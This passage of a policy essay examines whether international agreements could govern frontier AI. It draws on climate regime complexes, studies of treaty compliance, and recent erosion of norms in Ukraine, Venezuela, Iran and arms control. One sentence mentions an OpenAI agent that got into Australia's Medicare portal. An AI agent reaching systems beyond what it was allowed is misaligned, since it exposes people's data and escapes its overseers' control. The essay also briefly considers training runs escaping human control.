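The case for smaller arrangements draws on research about climate governance. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor observed that states had created a "regime complex" to govern the climate rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a loosely connected set of institutions, between one integrated system and a collection of unrelated bodies. The climate regime complex includes UN treaties, the Montreal Protocol, development banks, small clubs of countries and bilateral deals.

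Keohane and Victor gave three factors that might determine whether states end up with one institution or many. States have different interests, so they want different rules. They are uncertain what a commitment will cost, which makes them reluctant to accept a broad one. They also differ in how much they would gain from linking one issue to another. Climate change combines several problems, and a group that can solve one of them may be unable to help with another.

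They argued that a regime complex could work better than any comprehensive system that governments would accept. It is more flexible, because states can go further on some issues than on others, and more adaptable, because they can change one part without renegotiating the whole. But they did not think every regime complex was good, and proposed judging each one by its coherence, accountability, clarity, durability, fairness and use of knowledge. They were not confident that even a good one would solve the climate problem.

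AI governance is already moving at three scales at once, according to the Center on International Cooperation: through coalitions, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes where the other efforts might eventually come together. Different AI problems also need agreements among different groups of countries. Shah asked that AI never be used to target the systems that command nuclear weapons, and an agreement among nine countries would cover every nuclear arsenal. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would need almost every country to join.

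Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Security Council for "narrow agreements" that all countries could support. He seemed to have this kind of separation in mind. If talks on testing frontier models collapsed, the ban on biological weapons could survive.

### Coalitions and agencies that already exist

A former chief of staff at the OECD argues in IPS Journal that a coalition can start quickly because it doesn't have to wait for reluctant states. She points out that governments rapidly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. She argues that in both cases they began with the job that needed doing, and she wants them to create an international AI body the same way.

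She also describes how members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block criticism of itself. They also accept different national laws that achieve comparable results. An AI coalition could copy both rules. Members would keep the freedom to regulate in their own way, which China says it wants for every state, but none could veto a report that its regulator was failing.

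Existing agencies also have technical knowledge that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights, already has the members and expertise to write a standard for AI that helps land passenger jets. The International Telecommunication Union can do similar work for communications networks.

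But a frontier model can be used in many sectors. The same model may help a pilot, a doctor and a hacker, and it can be dangerous before an airline buys it. No aviation or telecommunications agency was responsible for supervising the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal. National governments often lack the right officials too. The IPS Journal article notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those that exist can't investigate or punish companies.

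### Would states choose the weakest body?

The main objection to a regime complex is that states can choose which bodies to join. A government that wanted to protect a careless developer could join WAICO, send delegates to the UN AI Dialogue and stay out of any body with inspectors. It could then claim to take part in AI governance without accepting any real limit. Companies could also move to countries that had joined only the weaker bodies. Even if nobody is cheating, problems can go unaddressed because each body may assume that another is dealing with them.

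Defenders of smaller arrangements reply that a single agency might be no stronger. If it needed the consent of every major power, its rules would probably be only as strict as the most reluctant of them would accept. In a regime complex, some states can adopt stricter rules among themselves. They can also put pressure on states that stay outside, as the Financial Action Task Force does by publicly listing countries with poor controls on money laundering, which makes banks wary of them. Shared definitions would also help. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, which would let different bodies compare their reports.

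This reply is more convincing for small countries, which need foreign chips, banks and customers, than for the largest ones. The IPS Journal article cites the 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which it says unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States.

An agreement that covers only some states also works less well for frontier AI than for the climate. If half the world cuts its emissions, the planet warms less than it otherwise would. But if every laboratory except one accepts a ceiling on training, that one can take the lead and build the dangerous model. A coalition without the United States and China would not cover most frontier training. It could still do a lot of good by agreeing on incident reports, testing standards and access for poorer countries, which are useful even when some states stay out.

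## Does law restrain states when much is at stake?

A ceiling on frontier training would require the United States and China to join and to comply even when breaking it looked very advantageous. Strategists who favour deterrence think no great power would do so. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether law changes what states do, and since about 2000 several of them have tested it statistically.

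### Why states might keep rules that nobody enforces

The best-known claim in law's favour comes from the American international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and that they rarely fail to meet their obligations. Most of those obligations are routine, like delivering foreign mail or leaving embassies alone, and governments ordinarily don't want to break them. A state that respects its neighbour's border for thirty years and then invades has still kept the rule on more than 99.9 per cent of days, so Henkin could be right without telling us much about crises.

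Chayes and Chayes (1993) write in *On Compliance* that they know of no one who has supplied evidence for Henkin's claim. They ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think it is equally impossible to prove the opposite claim, that states keep their promises only when it suits them.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner defend a version of that opposite claim in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that what lawyers call compliance is mostly a by-product of states pursuing their own interests. Two navies may leave each other's fishing boats alone because neither gains anything by seizing them. States may also follow a common rule because they all need one, hold back because a rival would retaliate, or obey because a stronger state forces them to. On this view, a treaty can still be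 useful because it defines what counts as cheating, but the legal duty itself gives states no additional reason to comply.

Chayes and Chayes think this misses how governments work. Officials follow treaty rules by default instead of constantly reweighing the pros and cons, and anyone arguing for an outright violation has a hard time persuading them. Governments also work out what their interests are during years of negotiation, so the treaty they sign tends to suit them. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that social and economic changes take. They recommend openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes, with little role for punishment.

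They acknowledge that security treaties require stricter compliance, but argue that even these survive serious breaches. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The United States complained for years and tied the issue to future arms talks, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

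Chayes and Chayes's most dramatic case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. State Department lawyers advised that Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an armed attack, so the United States could not lawfully use force on its own. Chayes and Chayes think this advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, though they don't claim that it settled the matter. Abram Chayes was the department's chief lawyer at the time, so he had inside knowledge but also a reason to view legal advice favorably. Kennedy also had a strong reason to avoid an air strike because it might have started a nuclear war.

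### High compliance and easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states keep most of their treaties, but doubt that this shows much, because the treaties may be easy to keep. They give the example of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, finds no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

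States choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty hardly needs enforcement because states gain little by breaking it.

They illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both do better if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. The only punishment is to suspend the agreement. A 5 per cent cut needs a threatened suspension of two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even the threat of ending the agreement forever can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions,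 but a state must always lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain by cheating.

Trade history fits this fairly well. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. When states agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer looks less impressive by this test, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

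The record of arms control is more mixed. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what they already planned. But the later START treaty cut warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so these cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. This is plausible for START but less so for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which the superpowers signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The argument also risks circularity, because a critic can dismiss any successful treaty by deciding afterwards that the parties would have done the same without it.

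The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, was among the most ambitious arms agreements ever made, and the parties broke it repeatedly. Two converted American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons although the limit for such ships was 33,000, an excess too large to be explained by vague wording in the treaty. Japan cheated systematically and often secretly. According to the historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about.

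### One hundred imaginary states

States choose whether to join a treaty, so comparing members with non-members can badly mislead. Suppose that, of 100 states, 60 would keep a certain rule with or without a treaty, and 40 would break it either way. If 50 of the first group and 5 of the second sign the treaty, about 91% of members will keep the rule, compared with 22% of non-members, even though the treaty changed no state's behavior.

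| | Keep the rule | Break the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 signatories | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 45 other states | 10 | 35 | 22% |
| All 100 states | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The treaty changed nothing, because 60 states keep the rule and 60 would have kept it without the treaty. It looks extremely effective because of selection bias, with 91 per cent compliance among signatories and 22 per cent among other states.

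Now suppose the treaty leads the five reluctant signatories to keep the rule. Compliance among signatories rises from 91 to 100 per cent. That rise is the treaty's whole effect, and it is easy to miss beside the much larger gap between members and non-members. To measure it, researchers need to know what the signatories would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

### Money and war

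Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise, under Article VIII of its founding agreement, not to restrict payments for things like imports. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. They also complied more when other countries in their region did. She thought they were protecting their reputation, and that they feared investors more than they feared the Fund.

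Jana von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that governments may accept Article VIII only once they are ready to comply with it. She tried to account statistically for reasons for joining that researchers can't observe, and found that the legal commitment then had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can attract states that are likely to comply and still hold them to their promise later. They compared similar countries that had and hadn't accepted the article, and still found an effect. The two sides used much the same facts, so they disagreed largely about which statistical assumptions to trust.

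States have more at stake in war. James Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, examined how well states followed rules on prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and other matters in the interstate wars of the twentieth century. He found that states tended to match their opponents' compliance or violations, especially when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification alone did little to restrain other governments.

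Law therefore seems to matter in war partly because it lets each side know what the other will treat as a violation. This is encouraging for rules on how armies use AI, because an enemy can respond to a breach. It is less encouraging for rules on training AI, because a training run can be kept secret and other states can't respond to a violation they haven't noticed.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) is the closest thing to a test of whether law restrains states over a technology they have thought decisive. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, sets out the simple case for the treaty. More than 190 countries have joined, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

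Selection could explain much of this record. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that many members probably never wanted the bomb and lost nothing by joining. Others may have wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, and then inspections and the threat of sanctions kept them from building it. A country may also join under one leader and regret it under the next, who can't expel the inspectors without revealing his plans. These countries all look the same in the data, because even a government that wants the bomb has a reason to deny it.

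Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to address the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, so membership appeared to cut the chance by more than four-fifths.

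Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own comparison is better than most, but it can't include ambitions that governments successfully hid. They calculated that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but suspects that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify.

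The treaty probably restrained some countries, though pressure from stronger countries helped a good deal. Chayes and Chayes recount that in the 1970s American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese plans for plants that could have separated plutonium for bombs. Both countries depended on the United States for their defence. Since the superpowers kept their own weapons, even a large effect from the treaty would mainly show that law can restrain countries that stronger countries are also trying to restrain.

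### A review of 224 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team combined the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly did not.

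The team also asked which features made treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise. This suggests that Downs and colleagues were right to worry about punishment, and that inspectors may achieve little if the violations they report go unpunished.

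The finding on enforcement is still only a correlation. States that plan to comply have less to fear from penalties and may be more willing to accept them, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. The protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included a plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, so the team didn't simply pick out a striking result afterwards.

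Treaties also had larger measured effects at signing than when they became legally binding. Hoffman and colleagues think negotiating changes what governments regard as normal, which would fit Chayes and Chayes's view. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already changing their policies.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a treaty with "no measured effect" may have failed, or researchers may not have studied it well enough. The review also left out agreements between only two countries, so its findings don't directly cover the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the nearest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

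Penalties work better on some countries than on others. *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) examined cases in which the United States threatened to remove trade benefits from countries that violated workers' rights. The best predictor of success was whether the country was a political ally, as measured by how similarly it voted to the United States at the UN, whereas scholars had expected the threat to work best on countries that depended heavily on the benefits. Allies may care more about American disapproval than about the money. If the same is true of AI, American penalties would be more effective against Britain or Japan than against China.

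### If AI could be decisive

Downs and colleagues' rule about punishment becomes very hard to satisfy when the gain from cheating is huge. Suppose an agreement is worth *V* to a state each year, and the state values each year's benefit at 95 per cent of the previous year's. If cheating ended the agreement forever, the state would lose 0.95*V* next year, 0.95²*V* the year after, and so on, for a total of 19*V*, so it should cheat only if it would gain more than that.

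If the state also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway, perhaps because its rival is cheating, it multiplies each future year by 0.76 instead of 0.95. The total loss that deters it then falls by more than four-fifths, to about 3.2*V*.

A state that built superintelligence might come to dominate its rivals, and would then have little reason to fear their sanctions. The other parties would therefore have to detect the project early and impose penalties within weeks or months, while it was still under way. States responded much more slowly to Japan's oversized warships.

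However, the gain from cheating depends on what governments believe about AI. If leaders in Washington and Beijing thought that a training run above the ceiling would probably escape human control, neither would want to start one. The treaty would then be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and would mainly reassure each side that the other had reached the same conclusion. If they thought the same run would win them lasting military superiority, a treaty with the same wording and ceiling would be extremely deep.

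Beliefs could also change after the treaty took effect. A new leader might be less worried about losing control of AI, or a promising experiment might make victory look closer. The state could then withdraw lawfully, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but a country that leaves may still need years to produce enough material for a bomb. A country leaving an AI treaty might already have its data centres running, and could prepare a large training run during the notice period.

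## How far have the rules between states eroded?

A government considering limits on AI will look at whether other states have kept their past promises. The recent record is discouraging. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine, the United States has seized the president of Venezuela, and most of the treaties that limited American and Russian weapons have ended. But states broke rules long before the 2020s, so we can't tell from a list of breaches whether the rules have weakened.

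### Telling erosion from a breach

Political scientists often judge a norm's strength by how governments talk about breaking it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) look for justifications and disapproval rather than whether states obey the norm, much as Abbott and colleagues separated the strength of law from obedience to it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States explained why it felt it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which suggests it expected others to disapprove.

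New norms often spread slowly at first and then very fast. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines, and by December 124 had signed one. Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm is strongest when people have stopped debating it. For example, few people now ask whether army medics should have immunity in war. So if governments start arguing again about a rule they used to take for granted, it may be an early sign that the rule is weakening.

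Arguments about a norm don't always harm it, though. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes about application (whether a rule covers a particular case) from disputes about validity (whether it should be a rule at all). A driver who insists he was doing 49 miles per hour accepts the limit of 50, but he would be disputing its validity if he said the government had no business limiting anyone's speed.

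In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute their validity, but tend to survive disputes over how they apply, as long as these don't become permanent. In the recent cases they studied, challengers began to dispute validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

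This research suggests asking whether a violator offers an excuse and whether others condemn it. It also makes sense to ask about penalties, because condemnation costs very little. That gives three tests of a breach:

1. Does the violator offer a legal excuse, or does it deny that the rule binds it?
2. Do other states condemn the breach?
3. Does the violator pay a price for it?

The answers say little about erosion unless they are compared with answers from an earlier period. If nobody punished an invasion in 1989 and nobody punishes a similar one in 2026, the norm may be weak, but it is no weaker than it was in 1989.

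### Conquest before and after 1945

Researchers have counted breaches of the rule against taking territory by force. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that attempts to change borders by force had declined markedly over the previous half century. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro used data beginning in 1816 and found that conquests accepted by other states were common until 1928, became rarer over the next twenty years, and almost disappeared after 1948. They give much of the credit to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as a tool of policy.

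The historian Nicholas Mulder accepts that conquest declined over the long run but disputes the turning point. In Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, he calculates that states took only about 2,850 square kilometres by force between March 1921 and April 1928, an area the size of Rhode Island. Conquest had therefore nearly stopped before the pact was signed. Mulder thinks the League of Nations deserves at least as much credit as the pact, and that an integrated world economy had made conquest less attractive. Conquest returned when that economy collapsed in the 1930s. If he is right, the norm against seizing territory may be only as secure as the trading system.

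Altman (2020) poses a more serious challenge in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, which uses new data on attempts to seize territory. It found that attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recent conquerors usually seize a small area and hope that nobody fights for it, and they increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

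Altman concludes that states hold back from aggression that risks war, but not from changing borders as such. He thinks large conquests declined because war did, whereas Hathaway and Shapiro attribute the decline in conquests to the outlawing of war. His later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts to seize territory between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The book traces many post-war conflicts to small seizures that the attacker wrongly expected to get away with.

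The two sides mostly agree that big annexations became rare while small ones did not. They disagree about the cause, which matters for AI. If states gave up big conquests because they accepted a rule, other rules might restrain them too. If they were only avoiding wars they might lose, a rule on AI would restrain them only if breaking it were similarly dangerous.

### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the kind of conquest that had become rare, but Russia still pretended to follow the rule against conquest. Vladimir Putin cited self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and when Russia claimed four Ukrainian regions that September, he appealed to their people's right of self-determination. Few governments found these arguments convincing.

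Other states condemned the invasion overwhelmingly at first. Russia vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly took up the war in an emergency session. Its main votes on the war itself show how that support changed:

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 141 | 5 | 35 | For |
| October 2022 (on the annexations) | 143 | 5 | 35 | For |
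| February 2023 | 141 | 7 | 32 | For |
| February 2025 | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
| February 2026 | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

Support for the General Assembly's resolutions on the war in Ukraine fell from 73 per cent of the UN's 193 members in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2025, then recovered to 55 per cent in 2026. The resolutions had different texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many governments also had reasons to abstain other than accepting conquest. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026), the Gulf states abstained in 2026 because of the peace talks, some of which they had helped to arrange. The United States said parts of the text would distract from those talks.

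The United States' change of position is more worrying than the vote totals. It voted with Russia in 2025, as the United Nations recorded, after supporting a similar resolution two years earlier. In 2026 the US delegation asked for a separate vote on the paragraphs about Ukraine's territorial integrity and international law, according to Arab News' *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026) reports that 69 countries opposed the American proposal and 11 supported it. So one of the norm's main defenders was unwilling to restate it, but most of those that voted chose to keep the paragraphs.

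Russia has faced heavy penalties for invading Ukraine. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and the Council of Europe expelled it. But China and India kept buying its oil, and the war went on. Fazal (2022) warned in *The Return of Conquest?* that the war could lead more states to absorb others by force. The penalties have probably made that less tempting for most countries, which would cope less well than Russia has with losing Western markets.

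Donald Trump's claim to Greenland, a Danish territory, is also a sign of strain. Before 2025, few people would have expected Denmark to need protection against an ally. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking the island by military force, although the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as attacks. A year later he said he wouldn't use force, but he still wanted the island.

### Venezuela

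On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, fought their way into President Nicolás Maduro's compound and took him to New York for trial. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people died, according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*. The raid tested the ban on force but not the rule against conquest, because the United States did not try to annex territory.

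The United States argued that its operation in Venezuela was not a war. Mike Waltz, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that it was a "law enforcement operation" against an indicted drug trafficker, and that he was not a legitimate head of state. South Africa's representative replied that a leader's alleged crimes don't excuse a breach of the UN Charter, and that one country can't make arrests in another without that country's consent. The University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* finds that neither of the Charter's exceptions to its ban on force seems to apply. The Council hadn't authorised the operation, and the United States presented no evidence that Venezuela was attacking it or about to.

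Under the law enforcement argument, the ban on force is valid but did not apply to the raid. Waltz came close to disputing the ban's validity when he said the United States would not let its rivals use the Western Hemisphere as a base. If a great power may decide who governs its neighbours, the ban hardly protects them.

Many states condemned the raid, including Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Russia and China. France said that violations by permanent members undermined "the very foundations of the international order". Other American allies were more careful. Denmark spoke of a dangerous precedent, while Britain called Maduro's claim to power fraudulent and reaffirmed its commitment to the Charter. Argentina praised the operation. Russia had little credibility in complaining of armed aggression while it occupied part of Ukraine, but its complaint suggests that it still finds the rule useful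 when another state breaks it.

The United States paid almost no price. It could veto any penalty in the Council, and no major economy imposed sanctions on it.

But the United States had done this before, in December 1989, when it invaded Panama and took its leader, Manuel Noriega, to Florida on drug charges. It claimed self-defence. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20, but there were few further consequences. Mishra (2026) reports in *Maduro seized, norms tested* that Waltz cited Noriega's arrest as a precedent. The two cases look quite similar on all three tests, so the raid on Caracas is better evidence that the ban on force has long been weak against superpowers than that it has recently collapsed.

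### The war with Iran

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to remove the threat from Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Iran had no known nuclear weapon in 2025, so it could not have been about to use one. The American argument therefore relied on a much broader idea of self-defence, under which a state may destroy a dangerous capability before its rival finishes building it.

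The war also hurt the attackers, since Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases. But a victim that can fight back usually will, whether or not the attack was legal. The penalties that matter for a norm are those that other countries impose because a state broke it, and Western governments imposed nothing on the United States or Israel comparable to their sanctions on Russia.

This is the recent use of force most directly relevant to AI. A government that bombed a rival's data centre could make nearly the same argument, that it had to act before the rival finished building something decisive. One or two disputed cases don't change the law, but if states keep making this claim and others don't object, the self-defence exception could grow to cover most of what the Charter was supposed to forbid.

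### The end of arms control

Arms control has declined in a different way, mostly through legal exits. Most of the important agreements that limited American and Russian forces are gone or no longer include both countries:

| Treaty | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Limited defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
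| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Limited tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021; other members remain |
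| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired in February 2026 |

The INF Treaty is the clearest case of an alleged breach. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and NATO agreed. Russia denied it, but still accepted that such a missile would have been illegal. The main penalty was the end of the treaty, which may have suited both governments, because neither wanted to be bound while China built similar missiles freely.

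Before New START expired, Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. No binding limit on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals replaced the treaty when it expired.

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully, with proper notice, has not breached it, so the tests for breaches don't fit most of these cases. The rule that agreements must be kept has survived better than the agreements themselves. But the broader expectation that the largest military powers should accept limits on their most dangerous weapons has become much weaker, because the two governments have let one limit after another end without replacing it.

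The landmine convention has lost members too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined. Lithuania also left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine convention, but the convention doesn't provide for suspension, and a member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

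More than 150 countries remain in the landmine convention, and those that left followed the withdrawal procedure and gave reasons. They were responding to a threatening neighbour, and didn't claim that landmines were now acceptable everywhere. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that the norm against landmines spread in 1997 although the United States refused to join. The recent exits suggest that a norm like this is still vulnerable in countries facing an enemy that hasn't accepted it. An AI limit without China or the United States would have the same weakness from the start.

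The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still has nearly all its members, but its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text, over its references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops had occupied.

Governments announced most of these exits months in advance, so lawful withdrawal may threaten an AI agreement at least as much as secret cheating.

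### Courts and organisations

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump authorised sanctions on the court's staff in February 2025, and by the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any American assets they hold and bar them from travelling to the United States. Those sanctioned can also lose bank cards and online accounts, because so many companies depend on American business.

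Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the International Criminal Court, and both say that it has no authority over their citizens. The court replies that it can try crimes committed on the territory of its members, whoever commits them. Lawyers could settle this ordinary dispute about jurisdiction in a courtroom. By punishing the judges, however, the United States is trying to stop them from deciding such cases at all. Seventy-nine states defended the court in a joint statement but did nothing that would make the United States reconsider.

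Anyone designing an AI agency should take seriously the risk that an inspector who reports an American company for breaking a limit will have her bank account closed. An accurate report and a charter that protects staff from pressure would not help her much if her bank feared the US Treasury.

On 7 January 2026, four days after the raid on Caracas, Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. They included the UN's main climate treaty, its scientific panel on climate change and the International Law Commission, which drafts and clarifies international law. Earlier American withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement also took effect that month.

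States are generally free to leave an organisation, so these exits were mostly not breaches. The WHO exit is a less clear case, because the United States left without paying all its dues. Trump's order didn't cover the IAEA, the International Telecommunication Union or the Universal Postal Union. The administration seems to stay in bodies that provide inspections, technical standards or mail delivery it wants, and to leave those it sees mainly as a source of expense or criticism. This approach is selective, but it still gives other countries less reason to expect that the United States will stay in a body whose decisions it dislikes.

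### The rules that still work, and an idealised past

States still follow the routine rules that make up most of international law, even during bitter disputes, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

States are also still making new treaties. An agreement on the high seas, which lets countries create protected areas in waters that no state owns, came into force on 17 January 2026. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 with no votes against. The United States took part in neither. The pandemic agreement left its hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that members had to agree on before anyone could sign. Downs and colleagues judge a treaty's depth by how far it changes what states would have done anyway. Both agreements are fairly shallow by that measure compared with a limit on nuclear forces or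 frontier AI, so although they are good evidence that states can still negotiate, they are weaker evidence that states will make sacrifices.

Some scholars think the claim that the rules have eroded depends on an overly favorable view of the past. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) found that most conquests after the Second World War went uncondemned, and that open acceptance was as common as condemnation. Compared with that record, the 141 votes against Russia look like unusually strong support for the norm against conquest. The paper suggests that the prospect of condemnation plays little part in a decision to invade, though it does not conclude that the norm has no force.

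Fazal points out that President Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity only after the United States had finished its own conquests. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, challenges the usual account that the norm came from the order built after 1945. He finds restraints on conquest among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century, even as they were taking over much of the world. A rule can evidently survive among powerful states while giving others little protection.

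Great powers did not always obey the UN Charter before 2022, though a newspaper reader could easily think they did. This history explains Venezuela well. It works less well for arms control, where the treaties existed and have now ended, or for the ICC, whose judges have never before faced sanctions on this scale.

### What has weakened and what has held

The clearest erosion is in the norm that the United States and Russia should accept binding limits on their strategic weapons. They had such limits for most of the half century after 1972. Respect for the independence of international courts has also declined, at least in Washington, and the states that object have not found a way to protect the judges.

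The norm against large-scale conquest has held better than the headlines suggest. Russia felt it needed an excuse for invading Ukraine, most countries condemned the invasion, and many punished Russia for it. The United States has become an unreliable defender of the norm, which is a serious loss, but only ten other countries voted with it to separate the words about territorial integrity from the 2026 resolution. The ban on smaller uses of force by great powers was already weak, and there is little sign that it has become stronger or much weaker.

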